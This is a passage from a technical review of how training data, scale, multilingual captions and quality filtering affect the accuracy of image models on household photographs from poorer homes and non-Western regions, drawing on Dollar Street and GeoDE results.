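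GeoDE gives a rough idea of how much of the improvement was real. The researchers tested the retrained model, which had not trained on any GeoDE pictures, on the 20 GeoDE classes that overlap with Dollar Street's. Retraining removed about 70% of the model's mistakes on Dollar Street but only a third on GeoDE. At a guess, at least half of the improvement on Dollar Street came from learning that test's labels and style. Even the GeoDE improvement may include some relabelling. For instance, the original model could only label hand soap as "soap dispenser" or "lotion", while Dollar Street has a topic for soap.

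The fall in GeoDE's regional gap, from 4.9 points to 1.6, is the best result in this group of experiments. The pictures came from different people under different instructions. The gap also shrank faster than the overall error rate, which it did not do when Ramaswamy and colleagues replaced the ImageNet pictures. The narrowing looks real, since the reported uncertainty is only 0.6 points either way.

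The reason for this result remains open. The retrained model was trained on thousands of pictures that the original never was, so the comparison did not hold the amount of data fixed. The researchers also did not retrain a second copy on the same number of Dollar Street pictures from Europe alone, which would have shown whether the variety of homes mattered or just the fact that they were homes.

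The result also mostly concerns groups covered in the training data, since Dollar Street includes all of GeoDE's broad regions. Japan, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Argentina are among GeoDE's main source countries but do not appear in Dollar Street. Comparing accuracy on those four before and after retraining would have been a fair test of unseen countries, but the published results are broken down only by region.

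### Why the pictures are hard

Part of the difficulty comes from the objects themselves. DeVries and colleagues suggested in 2019 that household items such as dish soap look different from place to place, and that items also appear in different settings, such as a toothbrush in a home with no bathroom. Gustafson, Richards and colleagues (2023) measured these differences in *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies*. For each Dollar Street class, they chose as typical the three pictures that an ImageNet model recognised most confidently. They then had people compare about 14,000 other pictures with these and mark which of 16 factors, such as pose, background, colour or texture, made each one different.

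Most factors were about equally common at every income. The exception was texture, which annotators marked for 10.2% of pictures from low-income homes and 2.0% of those from high-income homes. Roofs differed most between rich and poor homes, while pens and phones hardly differed. The loss of accuracy in poorer homes was three times as large for the quarter of classes that differed most between incomes as for the quarter that differed least.

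To find out which factors went with mistakes, Gustafson and colleagues calculated an error ratio for each,

error ratio = (P(factor | mistake) − P(factor)) / P(factor),

where P(factor) is the share of all pictures with that factor ticked and P(factor | mistake) is its share among the pictures the model got wrong. A ratio of zero means that the factor is no more common among mistakes than elsewhere. For CLIP, the ratio was 0.88 for texture, 0.76 for objects partly hidden behind something, and 0.73 for objects that looked too small. In low-income homes the ratio for texture rose to 1.7, and dark lighting joined the list. Setting mattered for particular classes. In African pictures of bathrooms and showers, an unusual background was the factor most associated with mistakes.

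These are associations, and texture can't explain most of the gap between CLIP's accuracy on photographs from low-income homes and its accuracy on those from high-income homes, which was 25.7 points higher. Even if CLIP had got every picture with an unusual texture wrong, that would account for at most about 10 of those points.

Gustafson and colleagues also ran a small experiment comparing a standard ImageNet model with one trained on the same images to rely less on texture. Accuracy on the low-income pictures marked for texture rose from 25.2% to 29.3%, so changing the training method can improve accuracy on some photographs from poorer homes without adding new ones to the training data. But when Richards and colleagues tested a model trained this way, the regional gap narrowed only from 5.0 to 4.7 points on GeoDE and widened from 15.2 to 16.2 on Dollar Street.

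Gustafson and colleagues found almost no correlation between image resolution and accuracy, which rules out low resolution as the explanation for lower accuracy on photographs from poor homes. Darkness or clutter could still contribute, since even a sharp photograph can be dark or cluttered. They also found only weak correlations between a class's accuracy and its number of ImageNet pictures. The training mix could still be partly responsible, because the number of pictures doesn't show where they were taken. For example, a thousand pictures of stoves could all come from American kitchens.

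### A straw mat filed under "bed"

The labels add to the difficulty. Gustafson and colleagues' annotators disputed the label on 2,476 pictures, or 18.1% of those they looked at. To check whether outsiders had failed to recognise local objects, the researchers showed the disputed pictures to people in several parts of the world. Annotators from the region where the picture was taken rejected the label 49.1% of the time, and annotators from elsewhere 46.8%, so many of the labels apparently seemed odd to locals and outsiders alike. Among the disputed pictures, people rejected the label on 88.4% of those labelled "toilet paper" and 83.5% of those labelled "refrigerators", but only 10.0% of those labelled "medication".

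One reason is that Dollar Street labels objects by function. In examples from Nwatu and colleagues, a straw mat that someone sleeps on is labelled "bed", and a piece of charcoal from a household in Malawi living on $84 a month is labelled "toothpaste".

Whether a model should learn these labels depends on its use. An assistant that describes a room to a blind user should call a sleeping mat a mat, but a survey of living conditions that counts where people sleep might classify it as a "bed". Fine-tuning on Dollar Street makes a model more likely to answer "bed", and testing on the same dataset treats that as the only correct answer.

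Nwatu and colleagues also tried CLIP search phrases that gave both an object's name and its purpose, such as a dishwasher that cleans dishes and utensils. With names alone, the match between pictures and phrases improved steadily with income. With name and purpose together, the match barely changed with income. CLIP found more of the right pictures from poorer homes and slightly fewer from richer ones.

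Adding photographs from more countries doesn't teach a model the names of distinctive local objects if the dataset has no classes for them. Nwatu and colleagues took the 100 rarest objects in their relabelled Dollar Street, such as calabashes and earthen pots, and looked for them among the official classes of seven well-known collections. Open Images, with nearly 20,000 classes, had 61. ImageNet's standard 1,000 classes included 8, Dollar Street's own topics 5, and GeoDE's 40 classes none. GeoDE does add Nigerian and Indonesian versions of objects that Europeans also own.

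### What a photograph costs

GeoDE's pictures cost $1.08 each, which covered pay for the contributors and the people who checked their work, but not the researchers' time. At that price, the 29,820 pictures in the training experiment cost about $32,000, or roughly $5,400 per region. Dollar Street relied on photographers, some of them volunteers, who spent up to a day in each home. The families received no money.

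A developer with a limited budget therefore has to choose which pictures to buy, and the single-region swaps suggest starting with pictures from the places where the model will be used. *DataS^3* (2025) is a benchmark for choosing training data for a particular use. Two of its test problems have GeoDE's pictures from Nigeria (2,155) and Indonesia (4,348) as their targets, each with all 40 classes.

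The price of commissioning pictures matters much less for retraining a model's last layer than for training a model from scratch. Enough pictures to change the results in this section cost a few tens of thousands of dollars. The original CLIP was trained on 400 million captioned pictures, and commissioning that many at GeoDE's rate would cost about $430 million.

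## From one billion to one hundred billion web images

CLIP-style models need so many images that developers collect them from the web instead of commissioning them, and collecting more usually leaves the mix of countries much the same. Basu and colleagues found that the same 12 countries were among the 15 most common in all three English-language collections they studied, although the largest has about 2 billion images and the smallest about 12 million. The top 15 countries supplied 77.2% of the images they could link to a country in the largest collection and 70.8% in the smallest. More web data may still help underrepresented countries, because even a small share of a very large collection is a lot of images.

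### Ninety-eight existing models

Richards and colleagues looked for the effect of scale in 98 existing models, ranging from small networks trained on ImageNet to CLIP-style models trained on 2 billion captioned pictures. For each test, they plotted the models' accuracy on it against their accuracy on ImageNet and used the slope of the best-fitting line as the rate of progress.

Each additional point of accuracy on ImageNet was associated with an average gain of 1.44 points on three standard robustness tests, which use sketches, artistic renditions and objects in unusual positions, but only 0.53 points on Dollar Street. The researchers put the first gain at about 2.5 times the second. Across the whole set of models, accuracy rose by 62.8 points on the standard tests, 33.5 on GeoDE and 18.9 on Dollar Street.

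Labelling errors in Dollar Street probably explain some of this lag, since a better model gains nothing on a mislabelled picture. If every model failed on the roughly 38% of pictures that Nwatu and colleagues found mislabelled, the slope on the rest would be about 0.86, still well below 1.44. GeoDE has cleaner labels, and accuracy on it also rose only about half as much as on the standard tests.

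The gap between regions did not close either. On Dollar Street, accuracy rose almost twice as fast on European pictures as on African ones, while on GeoDE the two rose at similar rates. Richards and colleagues concluded that regional gaps "more than tripled" from the weakest models to the best. The abstract of the published version, *Does Progress on Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Generalization on Crowdsourced, Global Data?* (2024), repeats the claim.

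The averages in the paper show a much smaller increase. On Dollar Street, the gap was 14.5 points for the average ResNet and 17.0 for the best CLIP model, an increase of about a sixth. On GeoDE, the gaps were 5.0 and 6.5 points. These averages and the tripling can both be correct because the tripling is measured from the weakest models, not from a typical ResNet. For 17.0 points to be more than triple, the starting gap must be below 5.7 points, which is plausible for the weakest models because a model that recognises very little anywhere can't have a large gap.

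Suppose a weak model recognises 12% of European pictures and 7% of African ones, and a strong model recognises 41% and 24%. The gap has grown from 5 points to 17, but both models do a little under 60% as well on African pictures as on European ones, and the strong model is far more useful in Africa. Saying that the gap tripled is therefore a poor summary of what happened to African users. It is safer to say that the gap in points did not shrink.

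Even the comparison between ResNets and CLIP is unreliable, because CLIP-style models could choose from the collections' own labels, while ImageNet models could only label everyday shoes as "running shoe".

*STAMP*, the 2026 paper on predicting performance on unfamiliar data, has further evidence that better models tend to have wider gaps in points. It gives each model a score,

STAMP = 1 − SV / AV,

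where SV is the average squared distance between a model's outputs for two pictures of the same class, and AV is the same average for two pictures of different classes. A score near 1 means that the model responds in nearly the same way to different pictures of the same thing. Among 27 ImageNet models, those with higher scores were generally more accurate on Dollar Street, but they also had a larger gap in points between high- and low-income homes (a rank correlation of 0.752). The relative gap, if anything, got slightly smaller (a correlation of −0.378, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance with 27 models). These were all ImageNet models, so huge web collections can't be what widened the gap.

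On Dollar Street, a performance gap between regions partly reflects income. Gustafson and colleagues counted 2,141 low-income pictures among the 3,864 from Africa and none among the 2,898 from Europe. A model that did badly on pictures from poor homes in every region would therefore look biased against Africa.

Richards and colleagues also plotted the regional gap against training set size and model size. On average the gap grew slightly with both, but the researchers say the uncertainty was too large to establish a trend. The comparison couldn't isolate the effect of scale, because it used 98 ready-made models, and those with more training data had learned from different websites, and often from captions instead of labels. The results do show that scaling in those years didn't eliminate regional gaps.

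### One pool of pictures, three sample sizes

An experiment at Google DeepMind avoids most of these complications. For *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025), Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues collected WebLI-100B, a set of 100 billion image-text pairs from the web. They removed harmful images and personal information but did not apply the usual quality filters, which they found can reduce cultural diversity. They then drew random samples of 1% and 10%, giving sets of 1, 10 and 100 billion pairs. Because the samples were random, each country and language makes up nearly the same share of all three sets.

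The researchers trained each model on 100 billion examples, counting repeats. Training therefore used each picture about 100 times with the smallest set, about ten times with the middle set, and once with the full set. Models of the same size used the same amount of computation and differed only in the number of unique examples. The models came in three sizes, all of a type called SigLIP, which is closely related to CLIP. The largest had about 600 million parameters, the numbers that a network learns.

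These are the error rates of the largest model.

| Test | 1 billion unique pairs | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming objects, ImageNet | 29.6% | 25.6% | 24.9% |
| Naming objects, Dollar Street | 50.0% | 48.6% | 47.4% |
| Naming objects, GeoDE | 6.0% | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| Naming landmarks | 48.1% | 40.1% | 38.8% |
| Guessing where a Dollar Street picture was taken | 64.6% | 59.1% | 53.7% |
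| Guessing the country of a GeoDE picture | 56.9% | 50.2% | 47.6% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that increasing the training data from 10 billion to 100 billion images does little for "Western-centric" tests such as ImageNet but brings significant gains on tests of cultural diversity. Their cultural tests include both naming things and guessing locations, and most of the gain came from guessing locations. Averaged over the three model sizes, this increase cut errors by 5.0 points in guessing where a Dollar Street picture was taken, but by only 0.2 points in naming the household object in it. The improvement in naming was smaller than the one on ImageNet, where errors fell by 0.7 points.

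The gains in naming objects were also less consistent. The last increase raised the medium-sized model's error rate on Dollar Street from 48.1% to 49.0% and made the smallest model slightly worse on GeoDE, but every model improved on every test of location.

Guessing where a picture was taken and recognising an object in it are quite different skills. In the location test, the model gets ten labelled pictures from each place and has to sort the rest by location. It could do this using plug sockets, floor tiles or the writing on a packet. To recognise a stove, it has to ignore most of those details. Better location guessing suggests that the model picks up more of what varies from place to place, but it is weak evidence that the model can recognise the objects in a Nepali kitchen.

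The researchers also estimated what would happen if training went on indefinitely. For each model and dataset they fitted the curve

error = αx^(−c) + ε,

where x is the number of examples seen, repeats included, α and c control the curve's height and how fast it falls, and ε is the floor it approaches. For the largest model, the floor for guessing Dollar Street locations fell from 61.0% with 1 billion unique pairs to 52.5% with 100 billion. The floor for ImageNet fell from 26.7% to 23.3%. But the floor for naming Dollar Street objects was 43.9%, 44.2% and 44.1%, so it didn't fall at all. For the two smaller models it fell by only 0.7 points.

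These floors are extrapolated from a handful of checkpoints, so their decimal places are unreliable. Still, they suggest that more unique web images would barely help on this test at any of the three model sizes.

The test itself may be the obstacle. Wang and colleagues used the same method as Gaviria Rojas and colleagues, matching 96 Dollar Street topics to ImageNet classes, and more training data can't correct a bad match between a topic and a class. GeoDE is now too easy to reveal much, because the largest model already names about 95% of its objects correctly. Nwatu and colleagues relabelled Dollar Street with the objects actually in the pictures, and their version would probably be a better test of what scale can do.

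### Rich and poor homes under scaling

Wang and colleagues also say that training on 100 billion pairs reduces disparities between groups. Their figures support this better for regions than for income groups. The table gives the accuracy gap, in points, between the best- and worst-served groups.

| Gap and model size | 1 billion unique pairs | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street income gap, small model | 32.5 | 29.9 | 29.0 |
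| Dollar Street income gap, medium model | 29.7 | 29.8 | 30.4 |
| Dollar Street income gap, large model | 32.2 | 33.0 | 32.1 |
| GeoDE regional gap, small model | 4.7 | 5.5 | 4.4 |
| GeoDE regional gap, medium model | 3.2 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| GeoDE regional gap, large model | 3.6 | 3.0 | 2.7 |

The income gap narrowed clearly only for the small model. The medium model named 33.7% of objects in the poorest homes (monthly incomes below $200) whether it trained on 1 billion or 100 billion unique pairs. The large model improved a little in the poorest homes, from 32.3% to 34.1%, and about as much in the richest, from 64.5% to 66.1%. Its biggest gain from the last tenfold increase was in homes with monthly incomes between $685 and $1,998, where accuracy rose from 58.6% to 62.2%.

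All three models had a smaller regional gap on GeoDE with 100 billion pairs than with 1 billion, although for two of them the gap was larger at 10 billion. The relative gap hardly changed. The large model made 1.75 times as many mistakes on African pictures as on European ones with 1 billion unique pairs, and 1.71 times as many with 100 billion. The researchers give no margins of error for these gaps, and changes of a few tenths of a point could easily be chance.

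Imbalances unsurprisingly persist when every sample has the same training mix. The gender imbalance also persisted. When the large model had to match random ImageNet pictures with either "Male" or "Female", it chose "Male" 86.8% of the time after training on 1 billion unique pairs and 86.6% after training on 100 billion.

### Is a bigger sample a more diverse one?

Random sampling keeps every group's share the same, so a larger sample is no more balanced than a smaller one, but it can cover more groups. If a certain kind of picture makes up a share q of the pool, a random sample of N pictures contains qN of them on average, and the chance that it contains none is about e^(−qN).

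For whole countries this makes no difference. Even a country that supplies one picture in a million would have about 1,000 in the smallest of the three samples. But a local type of oven that appears in one picture in a billion has a 37% chance of being absent from that sample, while the full set would have about 100 pictures of it. Scale therefore adds rare objects and customs that were missing before, but it only adds more examples of countries and income groups that were already covered.

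Wang and colleagues attribute the gains in guessing locations partly to rare cultural concepts that a model learns only from a very large dataset. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it directly. One could test it by training a model on all 100 billion pairs except those showing certain rare objects, and seeing whether the gains disappeared.

More examples of a group already in the data can improve a model's results for that group. Bengali accounts for 0.113% of WebLI-100B, or about 1.1 million pairs in the smallest sample, 11 million in the middle one and 113 million in the full set. As the data grew, the large model's error rate in finding the right Bengali caption for a picture fell from 88.2% to 61.2% and then to 56.7%. For German captions, it fell from 29.2% to 22.8% and then to 21.9%. The last tenfold increase lowered the Bengali error rate by 4.5 points and the German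 one by 0.9.

This fits the formula of Rolf and colleagues, in which a group with few examples of its own gains more from another batch. But the number of Bengali pairs and the total always grew together, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the formula's two terms. Results for Bengali may have improved because of the extra Bengali text, the extra pictures with text in other languages, or both. Separating these effects would require changing the mix, as the researchers did in another experiment by raising the shares of rare languages.

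Collecting more web images is also an indirect way to get pictures from underrepresented places. Basu and colleagues found that 3.8% of the pictures they could geographically locate in the English-language collections came from Africa. If that share holds for new pictures, a developer who wants another million from Africa has to gather about 26 million. That may still be cheaper than paying people to take a million photographs, but the model also has to process the other 25 million.

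Nor do more pictures from a place necessarily show more of it. Basu and colleagues measured the variety of pictures with the Vendi score,

diversity = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ),

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of a table of similarities between every two pictures, divided by the number of pictures. The score is 1 if all the pictures are identical and equals the number of pictures if they have nothing in common, so it works as a count of effectively different pictures. In the largest collection, the average score within a country was 16.4 for shops but only 4.6 for kitchens and bedrooms, the lowest of the 20 things studied.

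Across countries, the rank correlation between this score and the number of pictures averaged 0.54. It was weaker for some of the scenes that matter most for household recognition, at 0.36 for kitchens and 0.28 for houses. These figures compare countries within one collection, so they don't directly show what happens as a collection grows. The similarities also come from CLIP, which may miss some differences between kitchens. Even so, the weak correlations are a reason to doubt that ten times as many web pictures of kitchens would show close to ten times as many kinds of kitchen.

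### Which models the evidence covers

Some newer results come from models that learn from images without captions or labels. One of these, a mid-sized version of DINOv2, had the smallest regional gap on GeoDE (2.46 points) of the 98 models that Richards and colleagues tested, though its gap on Dollar Street was still large. The researchers took the GeoDE result as a sign that careful selection of training data helps, but DINOv2 also learns by a different method from most of the other models.

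*DINOv2* (2023) tested its largest model on 16,073 Dollar Street pictures from 289 homes. Performance was 25.7% lower for Africa than for Europe, and 31.7% lower for low-income homes than for high-income ones. The model was slightly fairer across regions and incomes than SEERv2, which was trained on geographically diverse pictures. Diverse training data therefore did not guarantee a smaller gap, but the two models differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of that diversity.

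*DINOv3* (2025) introduced a 7-billion-parameter successor to DINOv2. Its performance was 23% lower for the poorest homes than for the richest, and the relative difference between Europe and Africa was a little over 14%, compared with just over 17% for DINOv2. The 2023 paper put that DINOv2 figure at 25.7%, even though both papers report following the same testing procedure, so only the figures within the newer paper can safely be compared. They suggest some progress between the two generations, but DINOv3 is much larger as well as newer, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of its training data.

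These studies cover ImageNet classifiers, CLIP-style models and image-only models released up to 2025. *STAMP* is more recent, but it tested only standard ImageNet models on Dollar Street. None of the studies measured income or regional gaps in the general-purpose chat models of 2026, which many people now use to identify things in photographs.

The nearest evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who built their medium-sized models into PaliGemma, a system that captions pictures and answers questions about them. With the picture-reading part held fixed, PaliGemma's average score across a wide range of tasks was 75.1 when that part had trained on 1 billion unique image-text pairs, 73.7 with 10 billion and 75.3 with 100 billion. They found no consistent gain from more data, but they did not break these scores down by the income or region of the homes pictured.

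## English-only and worldwide image captions

The scaling experiment left the mix of countries and languages unchanged. One easy way to change it is to include captions in more languages. English makes up about 35% of the web data that Wang and colleagues collected, but many well-known models, including the original CLIP, learned from English captions alone. A developer who removes a Turkish caption also removes its image, which is more likely than an English-captioned image to show a Turkish kitchen.

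A model trained on captions in every language gets pictures from more places, but it also has to learn dozens of languages, which may hurt it on tests that name the classes in English. Machine-translating every caption into English can separate these effects, because the model still gets the extra pictures but has only one language to learn.

### Three versions of the same web data

In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) trained SigLIP models on three versions of WebLI, an earlier Google collection of the same kind as WebLI-100B. The first had only image-caption pairs with English captions. The second had worldwide pairs with captions in their original languages. The third had the same worldwide images, with non-English captions translated into English by Google Translate. Each model was the same size as the small model in the scaling experiment and saw 10 billion pairs, counting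 repeats. The researchers trained three models on each version to see how much results varied by chance.

| Accuracy on | English only | Worldwide | Worldwide, translated | Translated minus English only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street | 48.5% | 48.8% | 50.0% | +1.4 points |
| GeoDE | 91.8% | 92.0% | 92.8% | +1.0 |
| Landmarks in 84 countries | 43.8% | 46.2% | 49.5% | +5.6 |
| MaRVL | 68.3% | 69.1% | 70.0% | +1.7 |
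| ImageNet | 70.4% | 66.8% | 68.2% | −2.1 |
| COCO, finding the caption for a picture | 59.3% | 55.8% | 54.0% | −5.3 |
| COCO, finding the picture for a caption | 42.9% | 38.1% | 37.8% | −5.1 |

MaRVL consists of concepts and pictures chosen by native speakers of Indonesian, Mandarin, Swahili, Tamil and Turkish. COCO is a standard set of mostly Western pictures with English captions. All the differences in the last column are too large to be due to chance.

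Landmark recognition improved most, probably because a model can learn a landmark's name only from captions that mention it. An English-only model can learn the word "stove" because it appears in plenty of English captions, but one such model mistook the Milad Tower in Iran for the CN Tower in Canada, and a cathedral in São Paulo for a basilica in Montreal.

Without translation, the worldwide data raised the Dollar Street score only from 48.5% to 48.8%, which is within the margin of error. The untranslated model had apparently learned as much about the pictures as the translated one, but was worse at connecting them with English class names. When the researchers tested only the half of each model that processes pictures, by having it guess the country of GeoDE pictures after 25 examples per country, accuracy was 23.2% with English-only data, 37.1% with untranslated worldwide data and 36.5%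 with translated data. Guessing locations is only indirect evidence about recognising objects.

On Dollar Street, the English-only model correctly named 29.9% of objects in the poorest homes and 62.4% in the richest, a gap of 32.5 points. Training on translated worldwide data narrowed the gap to 27.4 points. That is smaller than any of the nine income gaps in the scaling experiment, although those models were trained on ten times as many examples and some of them were much larger. Changing the mix of data seems to have narrowed the gap more than adding unique pictures in the same mix did. Part of the narrowing may have come from lower accuracy in richer homes, since accuracy fell in North America and Europe while it rose in Africa and South America.

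Dropping the language filter adds only captions that are already on the web. On MaRVL, accuracy rose for the Indonesian, Turkish and Mandarin concepts but hardly changed for the Tamil and Swahili ones. Indonesian accounts for 3.2% of pages in WebLI-100B and Swahili for 0.046%.

The three versions also had different numbers of unique pairs. The English pairs are a subset of the worldwide pairs, so the English-only model was probably trained on each pair more often. In the scaling experiment, going from 1 billion to 10 billion unique pairs improved the small model by 4.1 points on landmarks, but by only 0.2 on Dollar Street and not at all on GeoDE. Extra unique pairs could therefore explain part of the landmark gain here, but probably not the gains on household objects.

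These differences don't appear on every multilingual test. Crossmodal-3600 has captions by native speakers of 36 languages, but Pouget and colleagues found no differences beyond chance among the three kinds of model when they used its English and translated captions. They looked through the pictures and concluded that tourists had probably taken most of those from non-Western countries. Of the 100 pictures from the Arab world, 12 showed cars.

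### Ending with English

A developer may want the gains on worldwide pictures without the loss on ImageNet. Pouget and colleagues trained models on translated worldwide data and switched to English-only data near the end. They also tried the reverse order, and mixing the two throughout. The total amount of training was about the same each time.

| Training data | Landmarks | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
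| English only | 43.8% | 70.4% |
| Worldwide, translated | 49.5% | 68.2% |
| Worldwide, then English for the last sixth | 45.9% | 70.3% |
| English, then worldwide for the last sixth | 46.2% | 68.5% |
| Mixed throughout, five parts English to one worldwide | 46.4% | 70.3% |
| Mixed throughout, half and half | 48.3% | 69.7% |

Pouget and colleagues recommend ending training with English captions because it improves cultural understanding without lowering scores on the popular tests. The switch didn't lower the ImageNet score, but it preserved only 2.1 of the 5.6 points gained on landmarks. The half-and-half mixture kept 4.5 of those points and lost 0.7 points on ImageNet, which looks like a better trade-off for anyone who cares about both.

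The main advantage of switching to English training is that it works on an existing model. About 50,000 steps were often enough, while training a new model on a mixture takes more than 12 times as many. These comparisons cover landmarks and ImageNet, so they don't show whether the narrower income gap on Dollar Street remains after the switch.

### What a quality filter throws away

Even developers who never ask for English captions can end up with mostly English ones. Many web captions do not describe their pictures, so developers commonly run each pair through an existing CLIP model. They keep the pair only if the model's lists of numbers for the picture, f(x), and the caption, g(y), point in similar enough directions:

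f(x) · g(y) / (‖f(x)‖ ‖g(y)‖) > t.

Here t is a threshold that keeps, for example, the highest-scoring 30% of pairs. The rule does not use language or country, but a CLIP model trained on English captions is bad at measuring whether a Bengali caption fits its picture, and tends to give such pairs low scores.

*Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) applied this filter to 12.8 million pairs from CommonPool, a collection of nearly raw web data. English captions made up 35.5% of a random sample, and 48% of them passed, compared with 30% of all pairs. This means only about 20% of captions in other languages passed, and the English share rose to about 57% after filtering. Pairs from non-Western country domains also passed less often than those from Western ones. Among English captions alone, this gap was smaller and sometimes absent, so language probably explains much of it.

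The filter's effect on groups of people was less uniform. Pictures in which software detected a single male face outnumbered those with a single female face by 42% before filtering and by 64% afterwards. But pictures that CLIP associated with Black people passed the filter more often than those it associated with white people, and those it associated with Asian people passed least often. Hong and colleagues caution that the filter may not have caused every difference, because some websites have better descriptions than others.

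Wang and colleagues measured how filtering affects the trained model. They built three training sets of 5 billion unique pairs each: a random sample of English pairs, English pairs that had passed a CLIP filter, and pairs that had passed a filter they had trained on multilingual web data. They then trained a medium-sized model on each set for 30 billion examples, so each pair came up about six times. The table shows the error rates.

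| Test | Random English | CLIP filter | Multilingual filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming objects, ImageNet | 24.3% | 23.9% | 26.5% |
| Average of 15 standard Western tests | 23.2% | 22.1% | 23.4% |
| Naming objects, Dollar Street | 49.4% | 51.4% | 47.1% |
| Naming objects, GeoDE | 6.2% | 7.2% | 7.5% |
| Naming landmarks | 44.2% | 46.4% | 70.2% |
| Guessing where a Dollar Street picture was taken | 72.5% | 82.8% | 87.8% |

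Compared with a random sample, the CLIP filter lowered the average error on the standard tests, which is why developers use it, but raised the error on every test with pictures from around the world. The random sample was also entirely English, so these losses are in addition to any that come from dropping other languages.

Training the filter on multilingual data did not solve the problem. That filter did worst on landmarks by a wide margin, perhaps because it rejected captions that gave only a place name. Yet it did best on Dollar Street objects, so filters can differ greatly in what they remove.

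Wang and colleagues also say that filters can hurt fairness. The multilingual filter supports this better than the CLIP filter does, since it widened the gap between Europe and Africa on GeoDE from 2.7 points to 4.4. On Dollar Street, the CLIP filter raised error by 0.8 points in the poorest homes and 3.4 in the richest, so it narrowed the income gap while making results worse for everyone.

Filtering does not always help, even on ordinary tests. *FineVision* (2025), an open collection for training models that answer questions about pictures, reports that removing examples with low quality scores generally did not improve performance. In *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026), a model helps choose its own training data. The paper warns that such a model tends to pick examples that confirm what it has already learned, and suggests filtering some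 groups less strictly than others.

### Translating before filtering

If a filter rejects good captions because they aren't in English, translating them first should let more of them through. Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues tested this in *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (2024), using 128 million image-caption pairs from the same raw web data that Hong and colleagues had audited. They translated every caption into English with No Language Left Behind, a model that covers 200 languages, then scored all the pairs with a filtering network and kept the highest-scoring fifth, 25.6 million.

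Captions originally in English made up 58% of the pairs that passed the filter without translation and 43% with it, and about a third of the pictures differed between the two sets. The researchers trained a CLIP-style model from scratch on each set for 128 million examples, counting repeats. They tuned the filter's strictness separately for the main kinds of data.

| Training set | Pairs | ImageNet | ImageNet shifts | GeoDE, worst region |
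|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered, original captions | 25.6 million | 31.6% | 26.0% | 68.8% |
| Same pictures, captions then translated | 25.6 million | 30.4% | 25.2% | 66.8% |
| Translated, then filtered | 25.6 million | 32.9% | 27.5% | 70.9% |
| English captions only, filtered | 16.0 million | 28.3% | 23.6% | 66.6% |
| Original and translated selections together | 51.2 million | 33.6% | 28.0% | 72.5% |

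The "ImageNet shifts" are six harder or unusual relatives of ImageNet, including sketches, artworks and a newly collected version of its test.

The most informative row of the table is the second, where the researchers translated the captions only after the filter had chosen pictures using the original ones. Accuracy fell on every measure, so the benefit did not come from having all the text in one language. Translation itself did some damage. Web captions are often strings of keywords, and the software sometimes misidentifies their language. For example, it treated a Romanian caption about a double bed as Catalan and produced "Bedroom floor Bastide L140K, married". Quality also varied by language. When the researchers translated captions into English and back, the meaning survived well for Bengali but badly for Marathi.

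The gain therefore came from selecting the images again after translating the captions. The new selection raised scores by 2.5 points on ImageNet and 4.1 on GeoDE compared with the old images and translated captions. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to greater cultural and linguistic diversity, and they show that the non-English captions and images differ from the English ones. They ran both groups of captions through the translator, so that both had the same translation quirks, and compared them using a similarity score from 0 to 1. Two random batches of captions from the same group scored about 0.96, while English against non-English scored 0.62. A simple classifier given only the image also correctly identified whether the original caption was English 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

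The improvement could also come from the filter having more pairs to choose from. Before translation, it could reliably score only the English third of the pool and some of the other captions. After translation, it could select the best-matched pairs from all 128 million. Better matches would improve a model even if the new images were no more varied than the old ones. The study did not test this explanation, which would require translating every caption while keeping originally English pairs at 58% of the selection.

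The researchers tried to separate the effect of the new pictures from that of the new captions by keeping the newly selected pictures but replacing their translated captions with ones written by a captioning model. ImageNet accuracy dropped from 32.9% to 28.3%, and they concluded that more diverse pictures may not be enough without the captions that came with them. On GeoDE, though, the model still reached 69.6%, slightly above the 68.8% from the original selection. They did not also generate machine captions for the original selection, so the effect of the pictures alone remains uncertain, as they acknowledge.

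All six GeoDE regions improved, with the largest gain in Africa (5.5 points) and the second-largest in Europe. The African figure comes from keeping the best 30% of pairs, a setting that worked poorly for the untranslated data. With each kind of data at its best setting, the worst-performing region gained 2.1 points. Captions in African languages were only a small part of the training set, so varied pictures from elsewhere may help with African ones. But pictures taken in Africa can also have captions in French, Portuguese or Arabic, and the study did not trace where the new pictures came from. The result is therefore not evidence that diversity helps a group missing from the training data.

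The ImageNet shifts do show a little effective robustness. The model trained on the best 30% of translated pairs scored 31.1% on ImageNet, below the best untranslated model's 31.6%, but scored higher on the shifts, 26.5% against 26.0%. On a plot of shift accuracy against ImageNet accuracy, the models trained on translated selections sit between half a point and a point above the line through the untranslated ones. This advantage nearly disappeared when the researchers trained the models for ten times as long.

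Translated captions can't supply information that speakers of every language leave out. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) tested one of Nguyen and colleagues' models on kinds of reasoning that captions rarely express, such as negation and the order of events. The model did worse than one trained on English captions from LAION. The comparison is weak because the LAION model had probably seen far more data, but the result fits the paper's argument that speakers of all languages omit much the same things.

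### Why ImageNet fell in one study and rose in the other

Both studies found that training on translated worldwide captions helps models with household pictures from around the world. On ImageNet, Pouget and colleagues found a loss of 2.1 points, while Nguyen and colleagues found a gain of 1.3 points.

Translation is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because both studies used it. Translating the captions raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.4 points over untranslated worldwide data in Pouget and colleagues' study, but lowered it by 1.2 points in Nguyen and colleagues' study when the pictures stayed the same. If translation were the reason, the two studies' results should have differed in the opposite direction.

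Nguyen and colleagues' starting point was only 58% English, but this doesn't matter much. The gain on ImageNet would have been 4.6 points when measured against their English-only model.

Filtering may help reduce the ImageNet loss. In a further test, Pouget and colleagues discarded about 60% of their data with a quality filter trained on worldwide pairs. The ImageNet loss shrank to 0.6 points and the gain on Dollar Street grew to 2.2, though the gain on GeoDE disappeared. But they trained these models on 1 billion pairs instead of 10 billion, so the shorter training could also have reduced the loss.

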